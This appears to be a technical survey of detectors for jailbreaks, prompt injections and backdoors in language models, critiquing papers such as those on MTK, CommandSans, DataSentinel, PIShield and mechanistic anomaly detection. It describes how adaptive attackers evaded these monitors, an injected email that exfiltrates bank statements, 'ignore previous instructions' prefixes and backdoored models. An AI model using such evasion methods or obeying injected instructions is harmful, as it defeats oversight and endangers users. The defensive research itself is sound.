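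| Model | MTK, mean AUROC | MTK, hardest attack | SelfDefend, mean | HiddenDetect, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.848 | 0.776 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.895 |

MTK is more consistent than its rivals, but it misses many more attacks when the false positive rate (FPR) must be low. Against GCG, an automated attack that adds a machine-generated string to a harmful request, MTK caught 93% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a developer gets about 54 false alarms for every attack caught at a 5% FPR, and about 14 at 1%. The 19% figure is rough because 0.1% of 500 benign prompts is only half a prompt.

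The test data also overlap with the reference bank, although Zhang and colleagues write that drawing the two from different datasets eliminates the risk of leakage. They generated the test jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, and their appendix lists 100 AdvBench requests among the bank's 800 malicious references. (The main text describes an even split among three sources, which would mean about 267.) The bank could therefore contain the original request behind a test jailbreak, which would make that jailbreak easier to catch.

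Another experiment in the paper suggests that this overlap matters little. Averaged across three sources of benign references, AUROC on Llama2 was 0.885 when all the malicious references came from AdvBench and 0.884 when they all came from SafeRLHF. If matching requests were responsible for MTK's success, AUROC should have been clearly higher with AdvBench. Both figures are lower than the 0.94 for the full bank, perhaps because the full bank is more varied.

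### MTK against an informed attacker

For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. They designed a separate attack for each detector and tested MTK and four others this way, all with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | TPR, Llama2 | Evasion success, Llama2 | TPR, Vicuna | Evasion success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
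| HiddenDetect | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Average of these four | | 0.60 | | 0.88 |
| MTK | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

The gap is large, and the four failures show that this style of attack can be very effective. But we can't tell from the table whether leaving jailbreaks out of its training data helped MTK. The other four detectors all need jailbreak training data, according to Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, and they also differ from MTK in what they measure. Either difference could explain the result.

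An evasion rate of 17% is still high for a security system. An attacker who made ten independent tries would succeed at least once 84% of the time at that rate, and 75% of the time at a rate of 13%.

The evasion rates are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues used their shortcut formula instead of checking whether each attempt both worked and passed MTK. On Llama2, 72% of attempts worked and 24% passed MTK, so the true rate could be from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna, it must be between 3% and 15%.

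They also tried 27 versions of the attack on Llama2, and by their formula, none had an evasion rate above 19%. In one version, 38% of attempts worked and MTK flagged only 52% of all attempts. The formula gives an evasion rate of 18% for that version, but the true rate was 38% if MTK flagged none of the attempts that worked.

### How strong the attack was

MTK's ranks are hard to attack with gradients, which measure how a small change to the input affects a score. A rank stays constant until two references swap places, then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker in the test instead had to optimize a smoother stand-in meant to move with MTK's score. Weak attack results could therefore mean that MTK is hard to evade or only that the stand-in was poor.

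The results suggest that the stand-ins were poor, at least in part. Zhang and colleagues used three of them and varied how much weight the search gave to evasion. With one stand-in, MTK's TPR rose to 100% in seven of the nine settings, compared with 93% for ordinary GCG attacks, and almost none of the attempts worked on the model. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, that attack was flawed. With the stand-in used for the headline figures, giving evasion more weight did not steadily lower the TPR, which it should have done if the search were making progress against the detector.

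The number of attacks in the test is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe 500 adaptive jailbreaks, but all nine TPRs they report for the headline stand-in match multiples of 1/21 (0.71, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.95 are 15, 16, 17 and 20 out of 21). That would be an unlikely coincidence with 500 prompts. If the headline TPR of 0.76 is 16 out of 21, its 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 92%.

Both models in the adaptive test date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, and all 27 versions of the attack ran on only one of them. Larger, newer models could organize harmful and harmless requests differently, which might help or hurt the detector. The benign test prompts came from Dolly, which also supplied 300 of MTK's benign references, so MTK's false positive rate of 4% to 5% may be higher on other traffic.

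Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might get harmful output while keeping activations close to benign ones throughout the network. The main contrary evidence is *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), in which attackers could get past every type of activation monitor tested, including anomaly detectors fitted to benign activations. MTK is newer and uses ranks, so it might hold up better, but its adaptive test is too weak to show that.

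### FrameShield, JailDAM and Gradient Cuff

Other detectors with components trained only on benign data also get information about harm from another source. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) introduces FrameShield, a detector designed for fluent jailbreaks. It tries to separate a prompt's request from its framing, meaning how the request is presented. A small network extracts the framing from the model's activations, and an anomaly detector learns the normal range of framings from about 1,200 benign prompts.

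FrameShield's score is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores the directions in which benign framings vary most (these account for 80% of the variance). This is one way to address the problem in the 1,024-dimension example, where ordinary variation hid the attack. But it relies on jailbreaks, because Farzam and colleagues trained the extractor on prompts that GPT-4.1 had generated partly from known jailbreaks. On prompts from the same collection, FrameShield's accuracy across eight models was 58% to 82% when it read the last layer, and 74% to 94% when the researchers used harmful prompts to choose the layer.

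*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks of models that accept both images and text. It does not read the protected model's activations, so it works with models whose weights are secret. GPT-4o wrote about 40 short phrases for each category of harm, such as "phishing attempts" under privacy, and JailDAM uses CLIP to measure how similar an input is to each phrase. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns the patterns of similarity that safe inputs produce. Its reconstruction error is the anomaly score, because a large error means that the pattern is unusual.

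JailDAM scored much lower in a later test than in its original paper. Nian and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.955 on three collections of jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues ran the official code on the same three collections, with benign inputs from the same dataset, and got average AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.593 for two models. MTK averaged 0.940 and 0.924 in the same tests.

The order of the inputs may explain some of the difference, because JailDAM replaces rarely used phrases in its memory with features of new inputs as it runs. These updates raised AUROC by about 0.05 in Nian and colleagues' tests. They might also let an attacker change the detector, and no adaptive test measures that risk.

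Gradient Cuff comes closest to benign-only training. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use only benign queries to set its threshold, and it has no harmful reference prompts. What it knows about harm comes from the protected model's own tendency to refuse. It works in two steps:

1. The model answers the prompt 10 times. If more than half of the answers contain a refusal phrase, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt.
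2. Otherwise, it adds a little random noise to the prompt's word embeddings, in 10 different directions, and measures how much the refusal rate changes each time. If the estimated slope is steep, it rejects the prompt.

The reasoning is that a successful jailbreak is often close to a refusal, so a small nudge can bring the refusal back. Suppose the model answers a prompt 7 times out of 10, but only 3 times out of 10 after a nudge of size 0.02. The slope in that direction is (0.3 − 0.7)/0.02 = −20. A benign prompt that the model answers every time, with or without the nudge, has a slope of 0. The method takes a lot of compute because checking one prompt can require 110 answers.

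At a target false positive rate of 5%, Gradient Cuff caught 88% of jailbreaks on Llama2 and 74% on Vicuna, averaged over six attacks. The refusal count alone caught 70% and 30%, so adding the slope helped more on Vicuna, which refuses less often.

Zhang and colleagues got much worse results for Gradient Cuff, with an average AUROC of 0.647 on Llama2 and 0.668 on Vicuna. For GCG attacks on Llama2, the AUROC was 0.570. But elsewhere in the paper they report that Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.855. The two tests used different benign prompts, which may explain the conflict, but the low figures are weak evidence against Gradient Cuff.

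Hu and colleagues also tested Gradient Cuff against adaptive versions of three attacks. GCG uses the protected model's gradients to search for prompts, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to write and revise them. The table shows the share of attacks that Gradient Cuff rejected.

| Attack | Llama2, original | Llama2, adaptive | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
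| GCG | 99% | 99% | 89% | 88% |
| TAP | 95% | 90% | 57% | 56% |
| PAIR | 77% | 78% | 69% | 36% |

Five of the six results barely changed or fell slightly, but on Vicuna the rejection rate for PAIR dropped by almost half. A test with GCG alone would have missed this drop, and Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test of MTK used only GCG.

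## Finding instructions instead of attacks

A prompt injection need not ask for anything harmful, so a detector such as MTK, which compares prompts with known harmful requests, may miss it. But data such as emails, web pages and database records should rarely contain commands to an AI, so a detector can look for any such command, malicious or not.

Harmless training examples for this proxy task are plentiful because the datasets used to train chatbots to follow instructions consist largely of commands to an AI. If a fraction a of attacks contain an explicit command, and the detector finds a fraction r of those commands, it catches a fraction ar of attacks. With a = 95% and r = 98%, that is 93%. Better training can raise r but not a, so the detector can't catch more than a fraction a of attacks. An attacker who knows that the detector looks for commands can lower a by leaving the command out,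 provided the attack still works on the model.

### How CommandSans cleans an email

CommandSans, from October 2025, removes instructions from a tool's output before an agent reads it. Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples each from BFCL, a benchmark for software tool use, and OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. They had GPT-4 tag every passage that gives an instruction to an AI, but not instructions to people. They checked 100 samples from each run by hand and found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average.

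They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model, to label each token 1 if it belongs to an instruction to an AI and 0 if it does not. Because the detector has to read the attacker's text, it helps that XLM-RoBERTa is an encoder, which labels text but does not follow instructions in it. When Das and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same tagging job, one injected email caused it to leave the attack untagged.

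One of their examples is an email to a man named John, which contains three requests:

| Request in the email | Addressed to | Token labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail an application to the sender's office | John | 0 | Kept |
| Pay the sender and email the receipt | John | 0 | Kept |
| Summarize the bank statements in the inbox and send them to an outside address | John's email assistant | 1 | Deleted |

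If John asks his assistant to summarize the email, the assistant receives only the two requests to John and can still write the summary. A detector that blocks whole documents would have kept the assistant from reading the email.

CommandSans leaves the payment request in the email, even if the sender is a fraudster, because the request addresses a person. This is harmless if the assistant only summarizes the email. But if John has told the assistant to deal with his inbox, the request could lead it to make the payment. Whether a sentence is a command to the AI depends partly on what the user has asked the AI to do, which CommandSans does not take into account.

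### Benign data alone, or with attacks added

Das and colleagues also trained a version, CommandSans\*, with attack data. They took samples from a public collection of direct prompt injections, tagged the instructions in each, and inserted the samples into 5,431 synthetic tool outputs, which made up more than half of the new training set.

For comparison, they trained a direct injection tagger on the same collection. It learned to label every token of a malicious sample as an injection, including tokens that weren't part of an instruction. The table gives the attack success rate for each defense, meaning the share of attacks that still worked with it running.

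| Benchmark | No defense | Direct injection tagger | CommandSans (benign only) | CommandSans\* (attacks added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 21.9% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| SEP | 68.3% | 65.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 56.5% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 14.2% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

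The benign-only version did much better than the direct tagger on every benchmark except InjecAgent. This is good evidence for the proxy, because CommandSans, unlike the direct tagger, was not trained on attacks. An off-the-shelf detector that blocks whole tool outputs stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed from 69% to 7%.

The two versions of CommandSans rank in opposite order on BIPIA and InjecAgent, probably because the attacks in the two benchmarks are worded so differently. In the InjecAgent setting, attacks begin with a prefix telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Direct injections often contain similar phrases, so CommandSans\* had many chances to learn them. Even the direct tagger, which was almost useless on BIPIA, cut attack success on InjecAgent by more than two-thirds.

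BIPIA hides plainly worded instructions, without stock attack phrases, inside emails, tables, news articles and code. These instructions are closer to the everyday requests in BFCL and OpenOrca. Adding thousands of conventional attacks to the training data may have taught CommandSans\* to rely more on typical attack wording or on the format of tool outputs. Two-thirds of its disadvantage on BIPIA comes from questions about tables, where 45% of attacks worked against it, compared with 11% against the benign-only version.

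This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two versions differ in more than attack data. CommandSans\* was trained for five passes through the data instead of three, on text with random characters and web formatting inserted. In a separate experiment, adding such noise to the benign data alone cut the share of instruction tokens found in AgentDojo outputs from 60% to 31%. The models may also differ in size. The main text describes both as the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, with 279 million parameters, but an appendix lists the benign-only one as the large version.

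The appendix also tests the proxy more fairly than the main comparison does, using two base-size taggers trained on nearly the same synthetic tool outputs, one with labels for instructions and the other with labels for injections. On AgentDojo, the instruction tagger flagged 93% of the outputs that contained an instruction to an AI, and the injection tagger flagged 52%. On Agent Security Bench, both flagged nearly all such outputs, but the instruction tagger also flagged about 70% of the outputs without an instruction, while the injection tagger flagged none of them. Looking for instructions can therefore find more attacks but also cause many more false alarms. The tagger trained only on BFCL and OpenOrca had no false alarms on those Agent Security Bench outputs, so ordinary benign text in the training data seems to matter a great deal.

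CommandSans used only benign data for training, but not for development. Das and colleagues monitored their models on recorded tool outputs from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and nearly nine in ten of the AgentDojo samples contained an instruction to an AI. These recordings presumably included attacks like those in the final tests. The results on BIPIA, SEP and InjecAgent are therefore better evidence of how CommandSans handles unfamiliar attacks.

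The defense's effect on ordinary work is hard to judge from 97 AgentDojo tasks. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 67 tasks without a defense and 72 with the benign-only version, a gain that must be partly chance. Gemini's total fell from 77 to 66. Das and colleagues report no significant loss, but a drop of 11 tasks is large enough to warrant a bigger test.

### The red-team study

None of the benchmark attacks were designed with CommandSans in mind, so Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to try to beat the version trained only on benign data. The target was an email agent that could read, search and send messages. Each attacker could place one email in the agent's inbox, and the user then asked the agent to summarize messages about the bank UBS. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the summary to an outside address or sent a particular message chosen in advance.

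The attackers had the source code and full details of the agent, but not the tagger's weights. After each submission they could see which parts of the email the tagger had deleted, which is more informative than a flag-or-pass answer. They could also turn the defense off to check whether an attack worked without it.

They made 360 submissions, and 2.8% succeeded, compared with 34.4% without the defense. (These percentages fit 10 and 122 successes out of 355, so the analysis may have left out a few submissions.) All but one of the successful attacks disguised the spelling of a command so that the tagger no longer recognized it. The other presented the goal as background information or rules instead of as a direct instruction.

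This is an encouraging result against real adaptive attacks for a detector trained without attack examples. But 2.8% is a rate per submission, and Das and colleagues do not report how many attackers succeeded. With 20 independent tries at that rate, an attacker would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Withholding the weights also protects the detector less than it seems to, because the training data are public and the paper includes the labelling prompt. A determined attacker could use them to train a similar tagger and practise on it in private.

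Das and colleagues trained CommandSans\* after the study, partly to resist disguised spelling. They report that it stops every disguised-spelling attack that had worked against the original version. Attacks succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, which fits 6 of 355. Only one success, a reworded attack, should have remained, so some emails that the original version stopped may have got past the new one. No attacker in the study had a chance to adapt to CommandSans\*.

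### Testing whether a model still does a secret task

Known-answer detection relies on a different proxy: whether hidden text can distract a model from a simple job. The idea first appeared in a social media post, according to *PromptLocate* (2025), and researchers later formalized it. It works as follows:

1. The detector picks a random secret key, such as a string of seven letters.
2. It tells a separate language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document it wants to check.
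3. If the model's answer contains the key, the document passes. If the key is missing, the detector flags the document.

The model should repeat the key when given an ordinary film review. If the review also contains an instruction to classify another sentence as positive or negative, the model may answer "negative" instead. The detector does not have to recognize the attack's wording, and the basic method needs no training. The method assumes that an injection strong enough to divert the agent will also divert the model that runs the check.

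That assumption often fails. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean documents and missed up to 21% of injections from an automated attack, even though the attack was not designed against it. Their own system, DataSentinel, fine-tunes the checking model to be easier to distract. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average surprise at the secret key when it reads document x, so a high value means that it is unlikely to repeat the key. Training minimizes

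(average ℓ over clean documents) − (average ℓ over injected documents),

with an optional weight on the clean documents. The model learns to repeat the key after clean text and to lose it after an injection. Before each of three rounds of training, a simulated attacker adjusts the injected documents to get past the current model. DataSentinel is therefore not benign-only, although it can build its simulated attacks from harmless tasks such as summarizing news.

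Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the method against attackers who had the weights but not the secret key. The injected task was always to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the user's task was one of seven.

| Detector | Attacks in training | Attacks missed, average of six other user tasks | Attacks missed when the user's task was the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
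| Known-answer detection | None | 33% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned variant | One simple, fixed attack | 28% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Attacks that adapt during training | 2% | 87% |

Training on a fixed attack hardly helped, while training on attacks that adapted to the detector cut miss rates on the other six tasks to between 0% and 6%. But a later paper, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), reports that adaptive attackers can bypass known-answer detection, and gives an example in which DataSentinel failed 100% of the time.

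DataSentinel's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. It flagged at most 1% of clean samples in the main tests by Liu and colleagues, which used short texts. But Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that it flagged every clean document in two collections of long documents. They split documents that were too long for a detector and flagged the whole document if any piece was suspicious, which may have raised the false positive rate. Long texts may also disrupt the checking model even when they contain no instructions.

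### What injection probes learn

A model's activations may already indicate whether it is reading an instruction. PIShield tests this with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts containing inserted instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. Because these requests are ordinary, the approach is close to the CommandSans proxy, but the probe classifies the whole text instead of labelling each word. It flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections on average. A probe on the same model before instruction training did not work well at any layer, which suggests that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions.

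Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against attackers with full access to the probe and both models. It missed 2% of attacks on one benchmark and none on three others. These low miss rates may reflect a weak attack more than a strong probe. They were almost the same as for ordinary attacks, the search ran for only 100 steps, and the results do not show how many attempts diverted the model. Bailey and colleagues' attackers, by contrast, got past every kind of activation monitor they tried.

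Detecting an instruction is also different from predicting whether the model will obey it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared five methods that read a model's internal signals. It used 2,000 injections and 1,000 benign prompts for each of two models, then separated the injections that worked from those that failed. The next table gives AUROC for PIShield and for Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

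| Detector and model | Injections that worked | Injections that failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma-4-26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma-4-26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at finding injections that the model had already resisted. A blatant command is probably easier for the probe to find and for the model to refuse. If this pattern is common, the shortcut formula for the evasion success rate makes a detector like PIShield look better than it is. The figures may be unfair to PIShield, though, because Gupta and Tembey gave it the user's task together with the external data, and the task is also an instruction. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors.

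Probes can also score well without learning to find the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. In the usual test, the attack examples are moments just after an agent reads an injection, and the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. A simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

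To find out what the real probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath matched each attack with harmless versions of the same moment. A clean twin is that moment in a conversation without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained a new probe with clean conversations and look-alikes added to the harmless examples, and with unformatted attacks added to the malicious ones. These are medians over the six models, at the default threshold:

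| Text | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched training | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

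The standard probe flagged most of the harmless text, which means that much of its success came from recognizing the point in the conversation, the formatting or instruction-like wording. Training on matched examples removed most of these false alarms in familiar applications and barely reduced detection. Kale and Vishwanath also changed the classifier, but with that change alone it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the data.

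The matched probe did less well in new applications. False alarms stayed low, but it missed 42% of unformatted attacks, partly because its scores were lower overall and the threshold was not lowered to match. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught 82% of attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks.

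The same training data also reduced a text-only filter's false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%, so the benefit is not specific to activations. In new applications, the filter caught only 38% of successful attacks with the threshold from the training applications. With a threshold set on the new application's ordinary traffic, it caught 87%, compared with 74% for the probe.

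These probes were all trained on attacks, but the experiment also matters for detectors trained only on benign data. It shows that harmless examples are most useful when they match an attack in everything except what makes it an attack. Adding only the clean twins, which come from the same moments as the attacks, reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding clean moments from other positions in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. A large set of ordinary traffic may therefore improve a detector less than a smaller set of well-matched examples.

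Matching also requires deciding what counts as harmless. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 65 injection wrappers from public benchmarks and places a harmful request and a harmless one in identical copies of each. A probe that learns to separate these pairs has to rely on the request, so it will probably pass a harmless request even when the wrapper tells the model to ignore its instructions. CommandSans will probably delete both requests, which is safer for an agent because an unauthorized request can do damage even when its content is innocent.

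### Commands without attacks, and attacks without commands

Real documents contain many instructions that are not attacks. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) points to the authority language in professional writing, such as a regulation that states what a company "shall" do or a financial report that explains what management expects. Pai argues that a tagger like CommandSans, which ignores the type of document, may mistake this language for commands to an AI and delete text that the user needs.

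This is a hypothesis, and Pai did not run CommandSans on these documents. A good reason to doubt it is that the training labels for CommandSans exclude instructions to people by design. But Kale and Vishwanath's best probe flagged a third of harmless instructions in familiar applications, so the distinction can be hard to learn. The SEP results also suggest that CommandSans deletes some harmless text. Its output matched the clean original exactly in only 82% of cases, compared with 95% for the direct tagger. The direct tagger left most injections in place, so this comparison presumably used texts without injections. If so, CommandSans altered 18% of clean texts, although the changes were small on average.

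Some instructions in data are meant for the AI and useful to the user, such as a line in a project file that tells a coding assistant how to run the tests. Deleting this line is correct behavior for CommandSans. Zou et al. and Liu et al. both acknowledge that their detectors may also flag legitimate instructions. More training on the proxy can't solve this problem, because helpful and malicious instructions are both true examples of what the detector looks for.

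The opposite failure, missing an attack that contains no instructions, is more serious for security. An attacker can influence an agent with false information alone. If a user asks for the safest car seat and a web page contains an invented crash-test result, the agent may recommend the wrong seat while following only the user's instructions. Deleting every command from the page leaves the false result in place. A known-answer check can also miss the attack, because the model can still repeat its key after reading the page.

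Several results fit this account. DataSentinel missed 87% of adaptive attacks when the injected task was of the same type as the user's task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's ability to change the answer by altering only the data. On BIPIA's questions about code, CommandSans reduced attack success only from 35.5% to 35%. Das and colleagues checked by hand and found that it had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code next to them.

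Even a direct request can fall outside what a detector learned to find. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that DataSentinel caught 38.3% of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Such an attempt may just ask for the hidden text, without trying to replace the user's task. DataSentinel was not designed to detect these attempts, so the result shows the limits of its proxy more than a defect in its training.

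Pai's own system, PARSE, is meant to handle injections that imitate professional writing and contain no obvious command. Language models identify the document type, score each sentence for suspicious direction, list the facts, rewrite the suspicious sentences and check that the facts survived. Documents that seem to contain little direction get only a simple paraphrase. The test used 122 tasks based on real financial, legal, medical, scientific and technical documents, but a language model wrote the tasks and the attacks.

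Without a defense, 25.4% of the attacks worked, and with PARSE 15.6% did. The difference of 12 tasks was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for multiple comparisons. Two much simpler methods, marking the document as external content and repeating the user's instruction after it, each reduced attack success to 18.9%. PARSE also lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed from 91.8% to 86.9%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how PARSE would perform against an attacker who knew how it scored sentences.

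## Detecting backdoors as unusual internal processing

An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak or prompt injection changes only the model's input. The attacker usually does this before the defender fits a detector, so the detector learns what normal activations look like from a model the attacker has already shaped. The attacker can also train the model to make its activations on triggered inputs resemble those on ordinary inputs.

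In a backdoored model, the trigger and the harmful output can both look innocent. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, tests whether a model produced an output by the same internal process that it uses on trusted data. Trusted data are inputs on which the defender is confident that the model behaves normally. For example, an image classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it detects wings, or because a backdoor responds to a checkerboard pattern. A detector could flag the difference without anyone understanding either process, which should be much easier than reverse-engineering the model.

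There is no standard definition of "the same process" that a detector could compute, so each detector measures a proxy, such as the distance between activations. A detector works only as well as its proxy tracks the process.

### Models that switch to a faulty rule

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many substitutes on models with a known second way of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing city populations and judging sentiment. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained any of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained any of 16 others.

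The detectors trained only on easy questions with four of the "correct" names. The test used hard questions and 12 new names from each group. A good detector had to flag the faulty rule without having seen it in training, and avoid false alarms just because the questions were harder.

An earlier version of these datasets used only two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice. With more names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition.

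Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but scores varied widely between tasks. In the next table, "average" is the mean score over detectors, and "best" is the highest score of any detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
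| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Some of the low scores come from problems with the models or data rather than the detectors. Llama never learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there was nothing to detect. In the population data, the correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions and never "true" for the hard ones. The detectors failed more clearly on sentiment, where the models did learn to switch rules but the average detector was still close to guessing.

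Some of the high scores are also suspect. Mistral did not learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet one detector reached 0.999 on that task. The detector must have responded to some other difference between the two groups of prompts, perhaps the names they contain.

Questions on which the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer provide better evidence that detectors can pick up a process. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differed. It could detect the switch without a wrong answer, although the names could have helped here too.

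Other kinds of activation detector added little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts unfamiliar features. Scores from detectors that measured how much each part of the model affected the answer correlated less, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

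The distance between the two groups' average activations mattered more. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the 1,024-dimension example, the ratio is about 0.035, and squared distance has an AUROC of about 0.71, so the theory and the experiment agree fairly well.

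The study tested anomaly detection under easy conditions, because nobody had trained these models to hide anything. Even so, no single detector worked on every task and both models.

### How functional attribution works

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do without activations. Their method measures whether trusted examples can account for the model's behavior on a new input. It builds on influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a training example affects a model's loss on some other input. (The loss is the model's surprise at a given answer.) The classical formula is

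−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ and ∇φ are the gradients of the two inputs' losses with respect to the model's weights, and the Hessian H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, and often H has no inverse at all.

Keenan and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the weights and record whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. If the model uses the same machinery for both inputs, a change that damages its performance on one should also damage it on the other. The procedure has five steps:

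1. The defender collects trusted inputs and splits them into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. The model answers every reference input and every test input. Its own answers serve as the labels, so the defender does not need to know the correct ones.
3. Starting from the trained weights, the defender takes many small random steps. The sampling set keeps the model working normally, and a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started.
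4. After each step, the defender records the loss on every original answer. The list of losses for one input is its trace.
5. The score of a test input is the average correlation between its trace and those of the reference inputs. A low score is a sign of an anomaly.

For example, suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted prompt. If their losses on an ordinary prompt are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the correlation with the trusted prompt's losses is 0.99. If their losses on a triggered prompt are 3, 6, 2 and 5, the correlation is only 0.14.

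### Why a backdoor might show up in flat directions

A direction in weight space is sharp if moving along it quickly raises the loss on trusted data, and flat if the loss barely changes. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to rely mainly on flat directions, because using sharp ones would damage normal performance and reveal the backdoor.

For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

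Σ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the components of the two gradients along direction i, λᵢ is the sharpness of that direction, and β and γ set how far the sampling moves. Sharp directions have a large λᵢ, so they get much less weight than flat ones. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term is zero.

The separation does not have to be complete. For example, a model might have two weights, a sharp one that random sampling typically moves by 0.1 and a flat one that it typically moves by 1. A trusted prompt's loss has a slope of 10 along the sharp weight and 0 along the flat one, and a triggered prompt's loss has slopes of 6 and 3. The triggered prompt's loss is steeper along the sharp weight, but moving that weight typically changes it by 0.6, while moving the flat one changes it by 3. Its correlation with the trusted prompt's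 loss is therefore only about 0.20, whereas an ordinary prompt with slopes of 8 and 0 has a correlation of 1.

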